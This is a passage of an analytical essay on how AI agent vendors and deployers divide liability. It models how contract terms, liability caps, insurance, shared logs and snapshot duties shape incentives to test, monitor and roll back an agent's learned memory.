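*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) treats tables of roles and analysis of causes as alternative ways to assign responsibility, but they seem more useful together. Before anything goes wrong, the vendor and deployer need a table so that someone does the monitoring and keeps the copies. After harm occurs, they need to know what caused it, and the records from that earlier work make the analysis possible.

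### Legal force

A responsibility table on a website is generally not a contract. If the software firm's contract with the retailer doesn't mention CoSAI's framework, the retailer can't sue the firm merely for skipping a task that the framework gives to developers. The framework sets no penalties and leaves liability to laws and contracts, and CoSAI advises firms to agree on consequences in their contracts.

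The table could still matter as evidence. A court deciding whether the software firm took reasonable care might look at what the industry recommended at the time, though a recommendation to guard against attackers would have little bearing on honest ratings. If the software firm stated on its website that it monitored every agent's memory but didn't, the retailer might have a claim for misrepresentation. Many contracts include a clause that they contain the whole agreement, which can make such claims harder to pursue.

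If the contract incorporates the table, a firm that neglects one of its assigned tasks is in breach, though the contract's liability cap and exclusions still apply. A contract that refers to "the current version" at a web address may let the vendor move tasks to the retailer by editing the page, so the retailer should attach a dated copy. Entries such as "shared" or "support" are hard to enforce because they don't specify what either firm must do.

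Incorporating the table can also hurt the retailer. If the table makes the customer responsible for monitoring, the software firm will argue that the retailer caused its own loss by not checking refunds. The retailer should accept that row only if it also gets the logs and reports it needs for monitoring.

The software firm may have accepted a similar table in its contract with the cloud company. That contract doesn't bind the retailer, so the software firm can't use it to give the retailer tasks it never agreed to. If the cloud company lost a week of notes through its own fault, the retailer would normally have to claim against the software firm, which could then claim against the cloud company.

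A responsibility table doesn't bind the burned customer, because she never agreed to it. In the EU, it can't reduce the software firm's liability to her under the Product Liability Directive, and firms can't use one to sign away their duties under the AI Act. In an American negligence case, the table might help her. If the two firms had agreed that the retailer would review safety conversations every week, and nobody there had opened one, she could use the table to show what the retailer had failed to do.

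## Which allocation leads to monitoring and rollback

A retailer that never reads its agent's safety conversations saves some staff time, but whether it saves money depends on who pays for the accidents it could have prevented by reading them. The table compares the main arrangements. The AI Act and FDA rows describe systems those rules cover, and the other rows describe the retailer's agent.

| Arrangement | Who must watch | Who can reverse the change | Who pays | What a firm gains by not looking |
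|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider; deployer as the instructions require | Provider; deployer can suspend use | Firms in breach pay fines, which don't compensate anyone | No known fault to correct or report, at the risk of a fine for failing to monitor |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No one | Software firm, if it hosts the memory | Software firm for the burn, retailer for the refunds | The retailer saves the cost of tests; the software firm gains little, since it owes the customer whether or not it knew |
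| North American case law | Any firm that could not reasonably leave the agent unwatched | Software firm | Mostly the firms at fault for the burn, retailer for the refunds | A chance to argue that it had no reason to know |
| FDA change plan | Manufacturer; hospitals largely by choice | Manufacturer | Outside the plan | The hospital saves the cost of local tests |
| Vendors' standard contracts | Customer | Vendor, with no deadline | Customer, above the vendor's cap | The vendor saves the cost of copies and logs |
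| The clause drafted for the retailer | Both firms | Software firm, within 24 hours | The firm that broke the clause, otherwise half each | Very little, since a missed test is a breach |
| Cloud responsibility tables | Often unassigned | Unassigned | Depends on laws and contracts | Each firm can argue that the task was the other's |

The software firm can usually restore the agent's memory, but it shares the refund loss only under the negotiated clause. The retailer has a good reason to check refunds, but it often can't read or restore the notes. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue more generally that a party that won't bear a loss spends too little on preventing it. OpenAI faced its angry users directly, which helps explain why it restored GPT-4o within days.

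### Two precautions and one loss

An invented example shows how the division of losses affects what firms do. Over one year, the vendor, which hosts the agent, can spend €20,000 on daily snapshots of the agent's memory and a log of changes. The deployer can spend €30,000 on weekly tests over the same year. If the agent learns a bad habit that year and nobody catches it in time, the accident costs €400,000.

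| Who acts | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 50% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Only the vendor | 35% | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Only the deployer | 30% | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Both firms | 10% | 40 | 50 | 90 |

The precautions work better together. Snapshots lower the chance of an accident by 15 percentage points on their own, but by 20 if the deployer also tests, because finding a fault is more useful when someone can undo it.

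If one party bears every loss, one useful precaution is missing. When the deployer bears every loss, it tests because testing lowers its expected cost from 200 to 150, but the vendor has no financial reason to keep snapshots. When the vendor bears every loss, it keeps snapshots because they lower its cost from 200 to 160, but the deployer doesn't test.

Now suppose the vendor bears a share *s* of each loss. If the deployer tests, snapshots reduce the chance of an accident from 30% to 10%. The vendor will keep them if its part of the saving covers their cost:

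*s* × 0.20 × 400 ≥ 20, so *s* ≥ 25%

If the vendor keeps snapshots, tests reduce the chance from 35% to 10%. The deployer will test if:

(1 − *s*) × 0.25 × 400 ≥ 30, so *s* ≤ 70%

Both firms therefore act if the vendor's share is between 25% and 70%, and the total cost falls to 90. At least one of them always has a reason to start, because the vendor would act alone if its share were above a third, and the deployer would act alone if the vendor's share were below 62.5%.

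Because this range is wide, negotiators don't need to find the perfect share. An equal split works as well as a carefully argued 40%. But the range shrinks as precautions become more expensive. If snapshots cost 50 and tests cost 60, the vendor needs to bear at least 62.5% of the loss and the deployer at least 60%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no split leads both to act, even though both acting would be cheapest, at 150 compared with 180 if only the deployer acted.

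Testing agents could well come to cost more than running them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of running agents is falling quickly while checking them takes scarce human time, so firms find it profitable to use unverified agents. In the example with an equal split, the deployer stops testing once the tests cost more than 50, although they are worth up to 100 to the two firms together.

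### How a liability cap changes the result

Suppose the firms split losses equally, but their contract caps the vendor's payment at 50 per accident. Snapshots now save the vendor only 0.20 × 50 = 10, so it stops paying 20 for them. The cap would have to be 100 for the vendor's saving to equal its cost.

| Division of losses | Vendor's expected cost | Deployer's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
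| Deployer bears everything | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Vendor bears everything | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Equal split | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Equal split, vendor capped at 50 | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Equal split, vendor capped at 100 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The lower cap saves the vendor 25 and costs the deployer 85. Vendors' standard terms often set the cap at about a year's fees, so a vendor would have no reason to keep snapshots for a deployer that pays less than €100,000 a year. Reputation can restore some of that incentive. If each accident also cost the vendor 50 in profit from lost customers, the vendor would stand to lose 100 even with the lower cap, and snapshots would just pay for themselves.

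Injury claims can have a similar effect in Europe, where the vendor can't contract out of them. Suppose each accident led to both the refunds and a €90,000 award to a burned customer. Snapshots would save the vendor €18,000 in expected awards, slightly less than their €20,000 cost. A contract that made the vendor pay €10,000 towards the refunds after each accident would make up the difference. A small contractual payment can therefore be enough to make a precaution worthwhile for the vendor when it protects against both kinds of loss.

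### When effort comes in degrees

Firms also choose how often to test and how carefully to read the results. Suppose each firm can spend any amount *z*, and its spending reduces an expected loss of 200 by 12√*z*. It is worth spending more until the next euro saves less than a euro, which happens at 36 for each firm. The total cost is then:

200 − 72 − 72 + 36 + 36 = 128

A firm that bears half of the loss gets only half of the saving, so it stops at 9. If both firms stop there, the total is 146, and no other fixed split gives a better total.

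Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) identified the general problem that people who share a result are tempted to rely on each other's work. Each firm makes the right effort only if it bears the whole loss from its own carelessness, but two firms that divide a loss can't both bear all of it. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) gives a full proof, which also covers complicated sharing rules with sudden jumps. The earlier example avoids the problem because each precaution is a yes-or-no choice, and bearing part of the loss is enough to justify it.

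One solution is to make the two firms together pay more than the loss. If each paid 400 after an accident, with the extra 400 going to a public fund, each would have the right incentive. But they would also share an incentive to hide the accident and keep the extra 400. Fines create the same problem, so this solution works best when someone outside the two firms can see what happened.

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, studied a closely related problem. A manufacturer chooses how well to make a product, its buyer chooses how well to maintain it, and neither can observe the other's effort. If a warranty covers part of the loss, each has a reason to put in less effort. Coricelli and Luini, in *Double Moral Hazard*, explain that both parties put in too little effort when each one's effort makes the other's more useful, as with snapshots and tests. The result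 is ambiguous when one party's effort can replace the other's.

Ordinary warranties reduce the problem by ending early. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, consider why coverage usually falls over time. The manufacturer fixes the quality at the start, so generous early coverage gives it a reason to build the product well, and lower coverage later gives the buyer a reason to maintain it. This works better for a kettle than for a hosted agent, because the agent's vendor has to keep taking snapshots and repairing the software for years. A 90-day warranty would have covered the retailer's twelve weeks, but the retailer alone would be responsible for a habit that formed in the second year.

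### A standard of due care

Holmstrom's problem arises when payments can depend only on the result. If they can also depend on what each firm did, a court or contract can set a standard and make a firm that falls short bear the loss. Suppose the contract in the variable-spending example requires each firm to spend 36. If the vendor spends 9 while the deployer complies, the vendor also bears an expected loss of 92, for a total cost of 101. If the vendor spends 36, its total cost is at most 92, even if it has to cover every remaining accident. The vendor will therefore comply, and so will the deployer for the same reason.

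The rule also works when snapshots cost 50 and tests cost 60, when no fixed split would. A low liability cap does less damage under this rule. In the original example, suppose the vendor owed nothing if it kept snapshots and the whole loss, up to the cap, if it didn't. A cap of 67 would then be enough to make keeping snapshots worthwhile for the vendor.

Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that such rules can make both sides careful if courts know the right level of care and can observe what the parties did. When courts make mistakes, firms can take too little care, or too much in order to avoid blame. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, considers the conditions for this to work unrealistic and would divide liability by how much each party's actions raised the risk. But *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) argues that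 dividing strict liability in proportion to contribution leads the parties to act strategically and leaves society worse off.

A standard of care seems the better choice for snapshots and weekly tests, because a contract can specify both tasks and each leaves dated records. The quality of an agent's memory design is much harder to specify, so a vendor could take perfect daily snapshots of a badly designed system and still meet the standard.

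Some accidents will happen even when both firms are careful, with an expected cost of 40 in the original example. If liability depends only on care, a firm has no reason to limit how much it uses the agent when someone else bears the cost of those accidents. Shavell calls this the problem of *activity levels*. If the vendor paid for every remaining accident, the deployer might let the agent issue larger refunds or handle more cases than is sensible. If the deployer paid for them all, the vendor would have less reason to improve the design. *Sharing Residual Liability* finds that dividing such losses may be best under certain conditions, for instance when the parties are similarly able to avoid the risk. The equal split in the retailer's clause is therefore a reasonable compromise, but there is no strong reason to think half is exactly right.

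### When moving liability changes only the price

The vendor and deployer might solve the problem themselves if they can agree on both precautions and each can check that the other carries them out. They will then want to reduce the total cost to 90, whoever bears the losses. If their contract split the losses equally instead of leaving them all with the deployer, the vendor's expected payments would rise by 20. The vendor would raise its fee by 20, and nothing else would change.

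*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad advice about cancellations. In the base model, only the agencies pay for such mistakes. In an extension, a regulator moves some of their liability to the provider. The provider then charges higher fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same.

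The result depends on assumptions that fit the retailer poorly:

- **The firms negotiate safety work.** In the extension, each agency and the provider agree on the agency's safety spending together with the fee, and the provider has already made its own investment. A software firm has to keep taking snapshots long after it has agreed a price, and the retailer may be unable to see whether it does.
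- **Fees depend on use.** Tsoy examines this extension only for fees charged per token. Many software firms charge a subscription instead.
- **The agencies are alike.** Real customers vary, and a vendor that can't tell them apart may charge a careful retailer for the risks of a careless one.
- **Safety work means training.** When the provider trains the model more, the agencies cut their own training by an equivalent amount until they do none. A retailer's tests can't replace a missing snapshot in that way.

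The firms must also be able to pay what they owe. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, though an appendix covers it. The model is limited to fairly small errors and excludes catastrophic ones.

If the price is fixed and the retailer can't see the vendor's effort, the allocation of losses matters again. A vendor that bears no loss will skip the snapshots, however high its fee. The firms could still agree to an equal split, since it saves them a combined 60. But the retailer may not know the probabilities, and a small customer usually has to accept standard terms.

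Even in Tsoy's model, the provider may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit. The agencies would collectively gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately. Snapshots could present the same problem. A software firm might build one good rollback system for a hundred retailers, but no single retailer would pay for all of it.

In the model, a regulator that adds liability instead of moving it affects safety spending in two opposite ways. The provider and agencies have more to lose from accidents, which encourages safety spending, but they also earn less from using AI, which discourages it. The first effect is stronger when spending can prevent most accidents. A vendor that must pay for harm it can't prevent may raise its price or leave the market instead of spending more on safety.

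### Losses that neither firm bears

A firm without enough money to pay for an accident behaves like one whose liability is capped at a low amount. If an equal split makes the vendor liable for 200 but it has only 50 in assets, it can lose only 50, so it skips the snapshots. Shavell calls this the *judgment-proof problem*. Possible responses include requiring firms to hold enough assets, regulating safety directly, and making another party with some control liable too.

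Insurance helps if the insurer can see what the vendor does. With an equal split and a deployer that tests, a fair premium for the vendor would be 20 if it kept snapshots and 60 if it didn't, so it would spend 20 on snapshots to save 40 on the premium. If the insurer can't check and charges everyone the same, full cover removes the vendor's reason to keep snapshots. Insurers often respond by leaving the policyholder to bear part of each loss.

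*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) addresses the risk that a defendant can't pay the victim. In its experiments with mock jurors, some of the blame shifted from the AI system to its user, which could reduce the victim's compensation. It recommends letting victims collect the full award from any deployer or user that failed to take reasonable care. If the software firm in the Florida example were bankrupt, the burned customer might get only $27,000 from the retailer, but under the proposed rule she could collect $81,000 from the retailer. The retailer would then have a good reason to ask about the software firm's finances and insurance before buying an agent. The paper presents the extra safety as worth a possible slowdown in AI adoption.

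Bargaining between the firms won't protect people outside their contract. Suppose an accident costs the two firms only 100, and the other 300 falls on customers who can't recover any of it. The firms' own total is 50 if neither acts, 55 if only the vendor does, and 60 if the deployer does, with or without the vendor. They would agree to do nothing, even with complete information and perfect trust. The total for everyone, including customers, would be 200 instead of 90. A customer who knew the risk might avoid the shop, but someone asking about an overheating appliance is unlikely to know how the shop's agent learns.

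### How liability can discourage monitoring

Rules meant to make firms careful can also have perverse effects. It is uncertain how common these effects are, but the incentives are fairly clear.

A deployer may avoid weekly tests because they create records that an injured person's lawyer can use. Suppose customers suffer the whole loss, the law makes the vendor and deployer split the compensation equally, and the vendor keeps snapshots. The deployer's expected cost is 30 + 0.10 × 200 = 50 with tests and 0.35 × 200 = 70 without them, so it tests. But if victims could trace only half of the accidents to an untested agent, the expected cost without tests would fall to 35, and the deployer would do better not to test.

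Shavell proposes raising damages to offset the chance that a responsible firm escapes liability. If half of the responsible firms escape, the others should pay double, which brings the cost of not testing back to 70. Courts may be reluctant to do this to a firm whose only failing was poor record-keeping. They could get a similar effect by presuming that a firm that skipped a required test would have found the fault.

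Ignorance may also be a weak defense. In a 1932 American case, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable after a storm because the boats lacked working radios that would have warned their crews. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer that ignores warning signs it already has is in a weaker position than the tug owner, who had failed to get the equipment needed to receive a warning. A software firm that stores every note but never reads them is in nearly the same position as that developer.

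A deployer that bears every loss may turn off an agent's learning even when it is worth keeping. Suppose learning is worth 120 a year to the deployer, and turning it off, so that the agent saves nothing, removes the risk. If both firms act to reduce the risk, learning costs 90 in total and is worth keeping. If the deployer bears every loss and the vendor does nothing, learning costs 150, so the deployer turns it off. This prevents harm, but the firms lose a useful product because they divided the losses badly.

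*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a similar reaction in medicine. An AI tool is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, and a physician who follows a wrong recommendation for one of them is liable. As liability rises from a low level, the physician uses the tool less for those patients. Once liability is high enough, the tool's maker improves its accuracy for them and use recovers. A vendor of learning agents might also improve its safeguards if enough customers switched memory off, but those customers would lose the benefits of memory in the meantime.

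Testing each change is a less drastic precaution, but strict tests block some good changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed updates. When the evaluator was strongly biased in the agent's favor, a simple approval rule let harmful updates through in 2,997 series, while a stricter rule let none through. With the smallest samples, however, the stricter rule's power to identify useful updates was only 53% to 76%, depending on the bias. That power reached 100% with four times as many samples, so a firm may be able to keep useful learning by paying for more tests.

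**Declaring very broad limits.** A vendor whose contract excuses changes within declared limits will want wide ones, as under the AI Act. The buyer can discourage this by making the vendor bear a larger share of the losses inside the limits when the limits are wider. Suppose the normal rate of unrequested refunds is 1%. A vendor that wants a 5% limit could pay for every such refund above 1%, while one that accepts a 2% limit could split the cost of those between 1% and 2% equally with the buyer. A wide limit would then be expensive for the vendor unless the agent stayed well within it.

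A vendor that discovers the refund habit in week four may delay the rollback for fear that restoring the old memory will look like an admission. The retailer has already lost about €133,000. If the vendor reports the fault and owes half, it pays about €67,000. If it waits to remove the habit quietly in an update planned for week eight, the loss will have doubled and its half will be about €133,000, but it will pay only if the retailer finds out. Waiting looks cheaper to a vendor that puts the chance of discovery below 50%.

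Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence removes part of this fear, because it generally stops a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. But a customer can still notice the rollback and ask what went wrong, and the rule doesn't cover everything the vendor writes about the rollback.

### Shared logs

If both firms can read a log of changes, tests and refunds, each can see whether the other is doing its job. The retailer might notice that snapshots have stopped, and the software firm might see that nobody has opened the weekly report. This makes a standard of care easier to enforce and makes Tsoy's assumption that the firms can negotiate safety work more realistic.

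Logs can also improve simple sharing. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that an exact division of the result can generally produce the right efforts if the parties can measure enough separate outcomes. For two firms that each make one kind of effort, its formula requires at least three outcomes. The retailer and the software firm could measure the rate of unrequested refunds, how many days passed before someone reported a rise, and how many hours it took to restore the old memory. They would learn much more about who was careless from these measurements than from a single figure for the year's losses.

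The main objection to sharing logs is privacy, since they contain customers' messages, and they may also reveal how the vendor's software works. The firms could share counts, dates and test results by default, and share the conversations themselves only after a failed test. They should also be careful about letting another AI system do all the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems can miss the same problems, so a favorable report may create false confidence.

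A vendor also needs a reason to accept the logs. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose one for agents that work inside users' accounts on other companies' platforms. A platform could not exclude an agent merely for being automated if the agent met requirements such as keeping audit records and letting users withdraw permissions. The agent's vendor would gain reliable access in exchange for allowing inspection.

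### Duties to keep old versions

A law or contract could require the vendor to keep snapshots. In the original example, a deployer that bears every loss would then test, because tests would save it 100 and cost 30. Both precautions would be in place at a total cost of 90, even though the vendor paid for no accidents. A regulator or customer would only have to check that the snapshots existed, which is much easier than judging how carefully a firm has acted. Unlike liability, the requirement would not depend on the vendor being able to pay for an accident. Keeping snapshots would still cost money every year, even in years without accidents.

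The snapshots also have to work. *EvoUndo* (2026) proposes letting an agent make a lasting change to its software only if there is a verified way to undo it. For example, before the agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds, the system records the 30 and checks that it can restore it. This check is harder for a learned habit that has no single old value. Chen and colleagues point out that a repair can cover only the summaries and skills that someone has traced back to the bad memory.

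Restoring an agent's earlier memory can cause new harm. If the retailer's agent goes back to its week-one memory, it may forget that it has already refunded a customer and pay her again. The restored memory might also contain personal data that another customer has since asked the firm to delete. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, therefore recommends separating what a system can reverse from what it can't. The retailer would keep its payment records and deletion requests outside the memory that it rolls back. The survey also found that research on agent memory doesn't report how often recovery succeeds, how much information it loses or what it costs. A contract could ask for these figures from a practice rollback.

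### Protection for careful firms and early reports

A cap does less harm if a firm must meet conditions to receive it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes limiting a deployer's liability, except for catastrophic or irreversible harm, while its agent operates within verified bounds that the affected people have approved. The same idea could apply to a vendor. In the original example, suppose the firms split losses equally and the cap of 50 protects the vendor only if it has kept snapshots. Its expected cost is then 25 with snapshots and 60 without them, so it keeps them, whereas under the unconditional cap of 50 it did not.

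Early reporting could earn similar protection. The vendor that found the refund habit in week four would pay about €33,000 if reporting it limited its liability to a quarter of the losses. Waiting would be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery were below 25%. The contract could also make the vendor liable for all losses after it learned of the fault. Waiting would then cost it about €200,000 if the retailer found out, and would be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery were below about 17%. The change log would help to prove when the vendor knew.

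This protection should reduce fines or what one firm owes the other, but not an injured customer's compensation. It also has to be small enough that the vendor still has a reason to keep snapshots, which in the original example means bearing at least 25% of losses. If a prompt report always cut the vendor's share to 10%, the vendor could save money by skipping the snapshots and reporting whatever went wrong.
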